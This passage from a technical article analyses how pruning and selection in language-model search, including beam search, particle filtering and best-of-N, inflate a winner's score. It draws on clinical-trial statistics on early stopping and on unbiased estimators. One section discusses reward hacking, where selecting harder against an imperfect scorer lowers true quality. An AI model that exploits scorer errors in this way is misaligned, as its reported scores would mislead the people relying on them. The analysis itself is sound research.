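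If the share of viable candidates stays constant, a wider search can do worse only if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed or correlated. Heavy-tailed noise produces huge errors almost as often as large ones, so a lead of one unit hardly matters among the top scores. The top-scoring candidate in a very large pool is then close to a random draw. In the example above, greedy search would fail almost 87.5% of the time, the share of non-viable prefixes.

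Correlated errors can make the search worse than random. Suppose 3% of the model's first steps contain the same mistake, and the scorer rates it above everything else. The mistake appears at least once in 39% of pools of 16 candidates and 86% of pools of 64, so greedy search fails more often with the larger pool.

If a beam keeps 16 of 64 candidates, only about two of the survivors would have this mistake after the first check. But the model writes four continuations of each survivor, and each continuation inherits its parent's mistakes. If the scorer keeps ranking the continuations with this mistake first, they take 8 of the 16 places at the second check and all 16 at the third. This doesn't happen in a drop-the-losers trial, because a surviving arm doesn't produce copies of itself.

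Yu and colleagues' first-step results fit this explanation better than they fit independent noise. If a program keeps only eight candidates, 3% of a pool of 256 is enough to fill every place.

### Losses over many steps

A search has to keep a viable prefix at every check, so small risks accumulate. If the probability of losing the last viable prefix at step t is at least δ_t, given that the search still had one, Joo and Klabjan show that the chance of surviving all T steps is at most

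(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)

If pruning has a 2% chance of discarding the right answer at each of 20 steps, the answer survives all of them with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about a third of the searches fail. To keep the total loss near 10%, as error spending would require, the program could have only about a 0.5% chance of discarding the right answer at each step.

A loss rate measured at one step doesn't necessarily apply to later ones. Suppose the 2% average comes entirely from hard prompts, which make up a tenth of all prompts and have a 20% risk of loss at each step. After 20 steps, nearly all the searches on hard prompts have failed, and the total loss is 10%. If every prompt had a 2% risk at each step, it would be 33%. A researcher would need to follow complete searches to tell these cases apart.

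Joo and Klabjan say that a spuriously high score becomes more likely as reasoning gets deeper. But their model assumes that the scorer's noise and bias stay the same or shrink as the solution nears its end. Under that assumption, deeper reasoning is more likely to fail mainly because it has more steps at which to fail, and the risk is highest at the early steps if the mix of candidates stays the same.

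Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, calculate how accurate the scorer has to be when a search draws its survivors at random, with better chances for higher scores. They measure accuracy by the Bellman error, which compares a prefix's score with the average score of its continuations one step later. An ideal forecast is a martingale, so it has no Bellman error.

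If each step can distort a candidate's weight by a factor of 1 + ε, then T steps can distort it by (1 + ε)^T. An error of 5% per step grows to a factor of 2.7 over 20 steps, and to about 17,000 over 200. But if ε is no more than 1/T, the total factor stays below 2.72 however long the solution is. Zhu and Lu prove that with errors of this size, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of T. If the Bellman error isn't small, the computation can grow exponentially. So a scorer that is accurate enough for 20-step solutions may need to have one tenth the error per step for 200-step solutions.

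### Keeping candidates that differ

If similar candidates share the scorer's errors, a program can reduce the risk by keeping candidates that differ. Joo and Klabjan call their version maximin search. It keeps the set of m candidates with the highest value of

sum of their scores − B × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs)

The program calculates the similarity of two candidates, which lies between 0 and 1, from the scorer's internal representations of their texts. The sum includes each candidate's similarity of 1 with itself and counts each pair of different candidates twice. B is the assumed size of the scorer's error.

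Suppose B is 0.3 and the program keeps two of three candidates, which score 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95, while the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Ordinary beam search keeps the first two because their total, 1.78, is the highest. Maximin search subtracts a penalty of 0.3 × √3.9 = 0.59 from that total, which leaves 1.19. The first and third total 1.70, but their penalty is 0.3 × √2.2 = 0.44, which leaves 1.26, so maximin search keeps them instead.

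The penalty is the largest total error that the scorer could make on the chosen set if its errors vary smoothly from one candidate to similar ones. Subtracting it gives the worst-case true value of the set, so the program chooses the set whose worst case is best. This interpretation requires a correct value of B, but Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the step scores vary within each candidate, and that variation need not reflect the scorer's actual error.

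They also prove that the penalty can break up a beam that contains only non-viable prefixes. Suppose the lowest-scoring prefix in a beam of w has a similarity of at least α to the others, and the best viable prefix outside has a similarity of at most β to them. If the viable prefix is behind by less than

B × (w − 1)/w × (α − β)

then maximin search will not choose that beam. With B = 0.3, w = 4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the viable prefix can be up to 0.135 behind. The proof doesn't guarantee that the beam it chooses instead will contain a viable prefix.

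Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. They also report an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search, but the gains in their results table are smaller.

| Language model and number of candidates | Average relative gain | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 28% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 3% | 1.3 |
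| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 26% | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 9% | 1.5 |

The large percentages come from two sets of 30 AIME problems, on which both methods rarely succeeded. For example, an increase from 4.4% to 8.9% is a relative gain of 102% but means solving little more than one extra problem. On MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems, the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 points. Four of the 14 best results were ties.

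The method added only about 0.3% to the running time. Its main drawback is that it keeps some candidates with lower scores. When the scorer is right and the best approach is also the most common one, the program therefore keeps fewer copies of that approach. Maximin search also drops a fixed number of candidates, whereas the interval rule of Qian and colleagues keeps every candidate that might be behind because of the scorer's persistent error.

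### Random survival

Particle filtering selects surviving candidates at random, so a low score reduces a candidate's chance of survival without ruling it out. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models. After each step, the program draws N survivors from the N candidates with replacement, so it may copy some candidates and drop others. On each draw, a candidate's probability of selection is proportional to e^score.

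In the earlier example for 17 × 24, four first steps had partial scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. On each draw, particle filtering picks them with probabilities of 33%, 30%, 20% and 18%, and it drops any candidate it never draws. Beam search with two places always drops the third candidate, while particle filtering drops it 41% of the time. But particle filtering also drops the highest-scoring candidate 21% of the time.

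The balance depends on the scale of the scores. If the program multiplies them all by 10 before the draw, the best candidate's chance rises to 73% and the program drops the third candidate 98% of the time, so particle filtering behaves much like greedy search.

With 64 candidates per problem, particle filtering outperformed both best-of-N and a beam search variant that runs several separate searches. On MATH-500, it beat that beam search by 8.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B (74.4% to 65.7%) and by 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (87.0% to 85.4%). Puri and colleagues note that running the scorer often adds a long delay and that some settings need tuning for each type of problem.

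Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that particle filtering can also lose viable candidates early (*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*). On 128 problems from MATH-500, the process reward model scored partial solutions of 1,000 tokens too high. When such a model also exaggerates the differences between candidates, resampling gives a few of them nearly all the places.

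Giannone and colleagues detect this with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared chances. For the four first steps, it is 3.8 on the original scale and 1.7 after the multiplication by 10. If it falls below half the number of candidates during the first half of the search, their program makes the chances more equal. They also use evenly spaced draws to pick survivors, so a candidate whose expected number of copies is at least one always survives. On the original scale, the top two first steps would always survive, and the third would survive 79% of the time.

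In eight comparisons, using two language models on 128 problems from each of four sets, plain particle filtering beat beam search four times, lost three times and tied once. The version with more equal chances beat beam search six times, lost once and tied once. Several of the differences were only one or two problems, each worth 0.8 points.

Yu and colleagues tested drawing survivors at random, weighted by score, at individual cuts of their beam search. With a temperature of 10, which divides every score by 10 before the draw, the cuts kept a viable candidate more often than cuts that followed the value model's ranking. The gain was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on unfamiliar Level 5 problems. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate was at most 11% more likely to be drawn than the worst, so the selection was almost random.

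The scores may still have been useful despite this result. The eight highest-scoring candidates may all be versions of one approach, while eight chosen at random spread over different approaches. Random choice therefore has an advantage when the goal is to keep at least one viable candidate, though it may keep fewer viable candidates in total. Yu and colleagues did not run complete searches with random selection, so its effect on the final answers is unknown.

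### Undoing a step

A program can also undo its mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a method that sometimes deletes the latest piece of text and tries again, with probabilities that depend on the scores before and after that piece. If a prefix scores too high, the program chooses it too often, but it also has more opportunities to back out once the continuations score badly.

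A simple task shows the kind of error that backtracking corrects. A model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and every string without a c is equally good. The scorer overrates any prefix that ends in a by 10%. A program that picks each letter in proportion to its score, without going back, will choose a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters in a short string, but a string of 10,000 letters would contain about 5,240 a's, well outside normal random variation. With backtracking, the finished strings have the right proportions if the program runs long enough and scores complete strings correctly, even though the prefix scores are still wrong.

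Zhu and Lu put the running time of this method at roughly the cube of the number of steps when the scorer's errors are small, so doubling the length of a solution takes about eight times the computation. The method also relies on an accurate score for the finished text. If the scorer gives a finished wrong answer a higher score than the right one, going back will not help.

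## How selection inflates the winner's score

A search can keep a viable prefix at every check and still return a candidate whose score overstates its quality. The program picks the winner for its high score, which can come from a good answer, luck or scoring error. Clinical trials have the same problem when investigators stop them early because the interim results look good.

### Trials that stop early for benefit

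Suppose investigators will end a trial if the new treatment is far enough ahead at the interim analysis. If the early results overstate the effect by chance, the trial is more likely to stop, and the high estimate becomes the final result. If they understate it, the trial is more likely to continue, and later patients bring the estimate closer to the true effect without fully correcting it. Trials that stop early therefore tend to overestimate the effect, while those that continue tend to underestimate it.

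Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues simulated this in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2023) for MUSEC, a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. The real trial came close to stopping early. At the interim analysis, 27 of 101 patients on the extract had relief, compared with 12 of 97 on placebo, and the test statistic was 2.54, just below the stopping boundary of 2.80. In the simulations, the interim analysis took place when 79.5% of the total statistical information was available, and the trial stopped if the difference in relief rates exceeded about 15.8 percentage points.

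| True difference, in points | Trials that stop early | Average estimate if stopped | Average estimate if continued | Average over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 18.8 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| 14 | 37% | 19.7 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| 18 | 65% | 21.2 | 13.2 | 18.4 |

Conditional bias is the average error among trials that end in a particular way. With a true difference of 14 points, it is +5.7 for trials that stop and −2.7 for trials that continue. Overall bias, the average error across all trials, is only +0.4.

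The two are linked by a short argument. Over all trials, the errors at the interim analysis average zero, so the high errors in stopped trials balance the low errors in the others. In a trial that continues, the interim data make up only a share t of the final data, so its interim error shrinks to t times its original size. In a trial that stops, the error stays as it was. What remains is

overall bias = (1 − t) × P(stop) × conditional bias of stopped trials

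For the middle row, this is 0.205 × 0.37 × 5.7 = 0.43, which matches the simulation. The bias is small here partly because the interim analysis comes late. An earlier analysis would leave more of the error uncorrected and produce noisier estimates.

Statisticians disagree about whether conditional or unconditional bias matters more. Robertson and colleagues see value in both but slightly prefer estimates that correct conditional bias. For a trial that selects a single treatment, they recommend the conditional view because people mainly want to know how good that treatment is. The same reasoning applies to search, because the user sees only the winner.

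### The dispute over stopped trials

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010), known as STOPIT-2, measured the overestimate in real trials. The researchers started with trials that had stopped early for benefit, then searched systematic reviews for other trials of the same question. Reviewers who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare. This gave 91 stopped trials and 424 others, covering 63 questions.

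For each question, they divided the relative risk in the stopped trials by the relative risk in the others. The ratio averaged 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.77. If the relative risk was 0.80 in the other trials (a 20% reduction in the risk of a bad outcome), it would typically be about 0.57 in the stopped trials (a 43% reduction). For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together showed no significant benefit.

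The gap was largest when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap. The stopped trials were also more visible. Five leading journals published 68% of them, compared with 30% of the others.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. In a letter to *JAMA*, Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) likened it to assigning patients to the treatment or control group after seeing how well they did. Trials stop because their results are good, so the rest will have worse results on average, even if every trial is sound. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, found that leaving out stopped trials also creates bias, because the remaining trials underestimate the effect and an average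 weighted by sample size gives too much weight to the most biased ones. Averaging all the trials, including the stopped ones, removed the bias.

In the MUSEC simulation, where the true difference is 14 points, stopped trials average 19.7 and continuing ones 11.3. Stopped trials are therefore 5.7 points too high, but the gap between the groups is 8.4 points, so comparing them exaggerates the stopped trials' error by almost half. Averaging all the trials, weighted by information, gives the correct 14.0. A stopped trial keeps its full interim error but has a weight of only t, the fraction of the planned information collected by the interim analysis. A continuing trial has full weight but keeps only t times its interim error. Interim errors therefore count equally in both groups and cancel on average.

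The exaggeration in STOPIT-2 is probably smaller, because many of its 424 comparison trials may have had no rule for stopping early. Half of them did not mention a monitoring committee. Bassler and colleagues had expected this objection. Their protocol, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (Briel, Lane and colleagues, 2009), included a second comparison, between the stopped trials and all trials together. This gave a ratio of 0.85, which would turn a relative risk of 0.80 into 0.68. That ratio may understate the exaggeration, because each stopped trial contributes to the average it is compared with.

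The critics Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming agreed that a trial stopped early for benefit tends to overestimate the treatment's effect, and wrote that statistical methods can correct for this. They objected to using the overestimate as an argument against stopping, because patients would go on receiving a worse treatment while investigators refined the estimate.

### Trials that stop for lack of benefit

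Futility rules produce the opposite error. When a trial stops because the treatment looks useless, that result is often partly due to bad luck. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues simulated cancer trials with two interim analyses and measured the effect as a hazard ratio, which is the death rate with the new treatment divided by the death rate without it. A lower ratio is better.

| True hazard ratio | Stopped at the first analysis | Estimate when stopped | Estimate after follow-up | Reached the end | Estimate at the end |
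|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no effect) | 50% | 1.14 | 1.06 | 21% | 0.92 |
| 0.88 | 22% | 1.10 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 4% | 1.06 | 0.89 | 94% | 0.74 |

When a trial of a useless treatment stops at the first analysis, the treatment appears on average to raise the death rate by 14%. If the investigators stop recruiting but keep following the patients they already have, the apparent harm falls to 6%. Follow-up also helps when the rule stops a good treatment by mistake. A treatment with a true hazard ratio of 0.75 looks slightly harmful when recruitment stops and moderately helpful after follow-up, although the estimate still understates the benefit.

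The last column shows that selection inflates the final estimates of the worst survivors most. Good treatments usually pass both analyses without luck, so their final estimates are almost unbiased. Useless treatments need luck to pass, and those that do appear to reduce deaths by 8%.

A dropped candidate normally gets no follow-up, so its low partial score is the only evidence about it, and false pruning can't be detected from the records. In the earlier calculation, the program kept 16 of 64 candidates at a correlation of 0.5 between partial and final scores. The survivors' partial scores were on average 1.67 standard deviations above those of the dropped candidates. If the program had finished all 64, the average gap in final scores would have been only 0.83. A developer reading the records would see the larger gap and conclude that the cut had separated good candidates from bad ones, even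 though it drops the candidate with the highest final score 29% of the time.

### Choosing the highest of many scores

Robertson and colleagues report that when investigators choose among several treatments, the winner's estimate is most inflated when the treatments are equally good, and that the inflation grows with the number of treatments. Best-of-N is close to this worst case because all its candidates come from the same model and prompt, so nothing distinguishes them in advance, and there may be hundreds of them.

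To calculate the inflation, we measure scores relative to the average for the prompt, in units of their standard deviation. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and quality accounts for a share r of the variance in scores. The covariance between quality and score is then r, and the variance of the score is 1. A candidate with score s therefore has expected quality rs and expected error (1 − r)s.

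This also holds for the winner, because the other candidates' scores provide no further information about its quality. If m is the expected highest score among N candidates, then

winner's inflation = (1 − r) × m

and the winner's expected quality is rm. The expected maximum grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard upper limit of √(2 ln N), which is 2.88 for 64 candidates, while the exact value is 2.34. The table assumes r = 0.64, which means a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality.

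| Candidates | Expected top score | Winner's true quality | Winner's inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.07 | 1.17 |

The inflation is always 36% of the top score, and the winner's true quality keeps rising. The program can therefore choose well even when the winning score is inflated. The inflation is a problem when someone relies on the score itself, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to show a user.

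Scoring the candidates again removes only part of the inflation. If half of the error variance comes from persistent scorer error, averaging an unlimited number of ratings would reduce the inflation for 64 candidates from 0.84 to 0.47.

### What pruning adds

Pruning can raise or lower the inflation, depending on what the partial score responds to. The table shows this for the earlier program, which starts 64 candidates, keeps 16 after a quarter of the text, and uses as many tokens as best-of-28. The table again assumes r = 0.64 and a correlation of 0.5 between partial and final scores. The last three rows differ only in the source of that correlation.

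| Method | Winner's score | True quality | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish all 64 | 2.34 | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Best-of-28 | 2.01 | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| Prune; partial score tracks only quality | 2.22 | 1.51 | 0.71 |
| Prune; partial score tracks the final score as a whole | 2.22 | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| Prune; partial score tracks only the final score's error | 2.22 | 1.26 | 0.96 |

In the fourth row, the partial score predicts the final score but adds no further information about quality. Pruning sometimes discards the candidate that would have scored highest, so the winner's score and its inflation are both lower than if all 64 candidates were finished. Pruning still starts from more candidates than best-of-28 does, so its winner is better and has a more inflated score.

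In the last row, which is the worst case, the partial score is raised by surface features that the final score also overrates, such as a confident tone. The program fills its 16 places with candidates that the final score will overrate, then picks the highest-scoring one. Its winner scores higher than the winner of best-of-28, but its actual quality is slightly lower. In the third row, which is the best case, the partial score's errors differ from the final score's, and pruning matches the quality of finishing all 64 candidates with less than half the computation.

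All three pruning programs report the same winning score, so nobody could tell them apart by their scores. Because equal scores do not guarantee equal quality, we can conclude less from the GPU comparison by Sun and colleagues, which matched best-of-N to Speculative Rejection on final scores. Their comparison with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge is better evidence, provided that the judge doesn't share the scorer's biases. Robertson and colleagues quote a similar warning from US regulators that early stopping can bias the estimate of any outcome correlated with the one investigators monitored.

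### Committing early to a leader

A program can also end a round of search as soon as it has found its winners, just as a trial can stop early for success. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this while running many beam searches at once. Candidates that finish a step early start on the next one without waiting for the others. Once the process reward model has given enough perfect scores of 1 to fill the beam, the system drops every other candidate, including those partway through a step. If the beam has only one place, the first perfect score ends the round.

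The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes early success rare, but perfect scores are common. A large share of steps received a perfect score even when a 3-billion-parameter model worked on olympiad problems. Ordinary beam search solved only 27% to 30% of those problems.

Even so, stopping at a perfect score is less risky than stopping a trial early. Continuing a trial would add data on the leading treatment, and the estimate would probably fall. In this system, the leading step is already complete and its score is final, so waiting could only produce rivals that tie with it. The rule does change tie-breaking by favouring candidates that finish first, often those with the shortest steps.

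Jeong and colleagues compared early pruning with ordinary beam search on three sets of mathematics problems, with four and eight candidates. Accuracy rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three, with changes from −1.01 to +2.97 percentage points. On MATH-500 with eight candidates, early pruning generated tokens 1.18 times as fast as ordinary beam search. Llama models gained less speed because their outputs received fewer perfect scores.

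The inflation comes from the perfect score itself. Suppose that steps scoring 1.0 are actually correct 90% of the time. Each score is then inflated by 0.1, whether or not the program waited for the other candidates. If the errors are independent, a solution with ten such steps has a perfect score at every step but is entirely correct only 35% of the time.

Choosing the leading candidate before its score is final would be riskier. If partial and final scores have a correlation of 0.5, a candidate whose partial score is two standard deviations above the mean will finish, on average, only one above it.

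### When more candidates make the answer worse

In the normal model, the winner's quality always rises with N. In practice, it can peak and then fall, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model, in place of human judges, as the standard of true quality and trained others to imitate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises their finding that, as optimisation against an imitation moved the output further from what the language model would normally write, true quality first rose with the square root of that distance and then declined.

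The distance is the KL divergence, which for best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Under the normal model, the expected maximum also grows roughly as the square root of ln N, so the model predicts the rise but not the decline.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains the decline with a curve. The curve ranks every answer the model might write to a prompt by score and shows the average true quality at each rank. As N grows, best-of-N picks from a smaller region at the top. With 64 candidates, half of the winners come from the top 1.1% of answers. Quality can fall with N only if the curve bends down somewhere, and it starts to fall once N is large enough for the winners to come from beyond the bend.

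As N grows, true quality can change direction more than once. Suppose the only correct answers are those that score between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, and those in the top millionth. Best-of-N is then right 10% of the time with one candidate, 93% with 30, about 1% with 10,000 and almost always with ten million. The claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) that quality changes direction at most once is therefore too strong. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that quality can't change direction more often than the curve of quality against score does.

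The distribution of the scorer's errors determines whether the curve bends down. Suppose an answer scores 10, and its true quality is either 0, with an error of 10, or 1, with an error of 9. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error is about 13,000 times as likely, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely however high the score, and the winner's quality levels off as N grows. If the probability of an error falls with the fourth power of its size, the smaller error is 1.5 times as likely at a score of 10 and 1.04 times as likely at a score of 100. This is the heavy-tailed case described earlier, in which the winner of a very large pool is close to a random draw.

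Normally distributed errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows this for answers that are either correct or incorrect. For example, suppose half of the answers are correct, and their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 2 is then correct 67% of the time, while one that scores 4 is correct only 14% of the time. Scores could easily vary more for incorrect answers in practice, since answers can be wrong in more ways than they can be right.

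Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, construct a case in which best-of-N's loss in expected quality grows with the square root of N. A scorer can be accurate on average but badly wrong about a rare answer. With a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.05, it could still overrate an answer by 0.91 if the model writes that answer three times in a thousand. A pool of 1,000 candidates contains that answer 95% of the time. In their construction, best-of-N loses at least 0.07 in expected quality with 64 candidates and at least 0.27 with 1,000.

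Khalaf and colleagues tested for overoptimisation with small trained scorers, using a larger reward model as the measure of true quality and 12,600 answers to each prompt. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell. In others, selecting by the score lowered true quality from the start, so the best policy was to ignore the scorer.

Gui and colleagues found that the problem was rare at the sizes they tested. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 17.1 points less accurate than choosing one at random.

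They also tested four reward models on mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem. None showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer.

These results don't rule out a decline at larger N. If a scorer is wrong only on the top 0.1% of answers, these errors can change accuracy by at most 3.2 points with 32 candidates, but by up to 63 points with 1,000.

Pruning makes it easy to underestimate how far a search has gone. In the example with 64 candidates, the program finishes only 16, but its winner scores 2.22 on average, which best-of-N would need about 46 candidates to match. Suppose a developer finds that accuracy peaks at 30 candidates and, to be safe, lets the program finish only 16. If the program chose those 16 from 64, it may already be past the peak.

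## Correcting the winner's score

Correcting an inflated score matters when someone relies on its value. The inflation does no harm if the program uses the score only to pick the winner. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged, and so does shrinking all of a prompt's scores towards their average by the same factor.

In the earlier normal model, the average winning score rises from 1.03 with four candidates to 2.34 with 64, while the winner's average true quality rises only from 0.66 to 1.50. A developer who compares the winning scores would overestimate the gain from the larger search as 1.31 instead of 0.84. To show users only answers with an expected quality of at least 1.5, a program has to require a score of at least 2.34. Another scorer trained on the winners and their scores will learn the inflated values.

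A correction can also change which candidate wins if it differs between candidates. Suppose the average score for a prompt is 6. One candidate scores 9 on a single rating, and quality accounts for half of the variance in such ratings. Another averages 8.5 over many ratings, and quality accounts for 80% of the variance in such averages. The best estimates of their quality are 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 and 6 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 8, so the program should return the second candidate.

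### Using only the data gathered after selection

In the first stage of an invented trial of six treatments, patients improve by 10, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 3. The investigators continue with only the best treatment. New patients in the second stage improve by 6 points, again with a standard error of 3. The usual estimate averages the two stages and gives 8 points, which is probably too high because the 10 was the largest of six results.

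The simplest remedy is to report only the new patients' average, 6. These patients had no influence on the selection, so their average is unbiased whatever selection rule the investigators used. But its standard error is 3 points, compared with 2.1 when all the patients are included. In MUSEC, the cannabis trial, only about a fifth of the information came after the interim analysis. Robertson and colleagues put the standard error at 11.1 percentage points for the later data alone and 5.4 for all the data. They don't recommend the method, because it discards most of the patients' data.

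### The Cohen–Sackrowitz estimator

In 1989, Cohen and Sackrowitz found a way to use the first-stage data without the bias. They hold the two-stage average fixed and consider which pairs of first- and second-stage results could have produced it. Results of 10 and 6, 9 and 7, and 7 and 9 all average 8, but the last pair is ruled out here because a treatment with a first-stage result of 7 would have lost to the runner-up's 8. Their estimate is the average second-stage result over all the pairs in which the treatment would still have won.

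Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of the two stages, M the usual estimate (weighted by precision if the stages differ in size) and R the runner-up's first-stage result. For normally distributed results, the estimate is

M − s₂²/√(s₁² + s₂²) × φ(W)/Φ(W)

where W = √(s₁² + s₂²) × (M − R)/s₁², φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left. In the example, M and R are both 8, so W is 0 and φ(W)/Φ(W) is 0.80. The correction is 2.12 × 0.80 = 1.7 points, which leaves 6.3. If the runner-up had scored 5, the correction would have been only 0.3, because the winner would hardly have needed luck.

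This estimator has the smallest variance of any that is unbiased for the selected treatment, but its formula assumes that the variances are known and that the treatment was chosen by rank alone. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances* (Robertson and Glimm, 2018) removes the first assumption and also allows for several selected treatments. If the trial could also have stopped for futility, the estimator is biased and needs a new derivation, according to *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping*. The second-stage average remains unbiased even then.

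*Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) extends the method to trials that drop treatments at several stages. For three stages, its unbiased estimator amounts to using the two-stage formula on the first and last stages, with the runner-up's result replaced by the lowest first-stage result that would have kept the winner in the trial at both cuts. The winner's second-stage result helps to set this limit but is not included in the average, so the estimator wastes some information.

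Suppose the investigators had kept the best two treatments for a second stage, in which the leader improved patients by 7 points and its rival by 8. The leader would still be ahead, 17 to 16 in total, but would have lost if its first-stage result had been below 9. If it then improves patients by 6 points in a third stage, the usual estimate is 7.7 and the unbiased one is 5.6, which is lower than any of its three results. An unbiased estimator is right on average but can still give an odd estimate in a single close trial. Bowden and Glimm also offer an estimator that uses all three stages but ignores the first cut, which makes it slightly biased.

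### Shrinkage towards the group average

Shrinkage accepts some bias in return for a smaller typical error. It assumes that the treatments' true effects come from one normal distribution, so an extreme result is probably part luck. For k treatments, the statistician moves each first-stage result towards the group average by the fraction

C = (k − 3) × s₁² / (sum of squared distances from the average)

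and replaces C with 1 if it is larger than 1. In the example, the group average is 5 and the squared distances add up to 60, so C is 3 × 9/60 = 0.45. The winner's 10 becomes 10 − 0.45 × 5 = 7.75. Carreras and Brannath then average this figure with the second-stage result, which gives 6.9. The second-stage result needs no shrinking for selection, because nobody selected on it.

Bowden, Brannath and Glimm (2014), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean*, compared five versions of shrinkage with the other estimators in simulated trials of six treatments. The last two columns of the table show their results converted to the scale of the example. Typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random variation.

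| Method | Estimate in the example | Typical error if all six treatments are equal | Typical error if one is better by 4.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both stages | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Second stage only | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cohen–Sackrowitz | 6.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Shrinkage | 6.9 | 1.4 to 2.0 | 2.1 to 2.2 |

Both unbiased methods have a larger typical error than the biased average they replace. Shrinkage has the smallest typical error, but its advantage narrows when one treatment stands out, because it then pulls a real difference towards the average. In another scenario with one better treatment, one version of shrinkage underestimated the winner by more than half a standard error on average.

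### Median-unbiased estimates

An estimate is median-unbiased if it is as likely to be too high as too low. To get such an estimate, the statistician finds the true effect that would give a 50% probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed. If the trial could have stopped early, the statistician first has to decide which results count as more favourable. A common choice is to rank any early success above any result at the final analysis.

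Median-unbiased estimation works for designs that the other methods cannot handle. The MUSEC investigators cut the planned sample from 400 to 300 at the interim analysis. Robertson and colleagues note that only median-unbiased estimators are available for a trial that both changes its size and can stop early, so they ignore the change to compare all the methods on the trial's data.

| Estimate of the difference in relief rates | Points | Standard error |
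|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| Median-unbiased, over all possible trials | 13.4 | 5.4 |
| Median-unbiased, given that the trial continued | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Mean-unbiased, given that the trial continued | 17.2 | 7.1 |
| Data after the interim analysis only | 11.4 | 11.1 |

The corrections go in opposite directions because the unadjusted estimate is slightly too high on average over all possible trials, but too low in trials that continue past the interim analysis, as MUSEC did. An investigator who chose among these estimates after seeing them could report almost any benefit from 11 to 19 points. Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing one adjusted estimate in advance as the main one and reporting it beside the unadjusted estimate.

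A search program would face the same problem if it kept requesting new ratings of an answer and stopped once their average passed a threshold. The median-unbiased estimate would suit that case if quality is a matter of degree, but it is of little use if an answer is simply right or wrong. If 70% of answers are right, the median answer is right, and the median doesn't reflect the 30% that are wrong.

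### A fresh score from another scorer

For a language model's answer, the equivalent of second-stage patients is a score from a second scorer that the program did not use for pruning or for the final choice. The program has to report this score however low it is. If it rejects winners with low second scores, it is selecting on the second score too, which inflates it.

The fresh score is unbiased only if the two scorers' errors are unrelated. Suppose their errors are normally distributed and equally large, with correlation c. When the first scorer overrates the winner by some amount, the second overrates it by c times as much on average. With 64 candidates, the remaining inflation is therefore c × 0.84.

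| Second rating of the winner | Error correlation | Expected second rating | Remaining inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scorer | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
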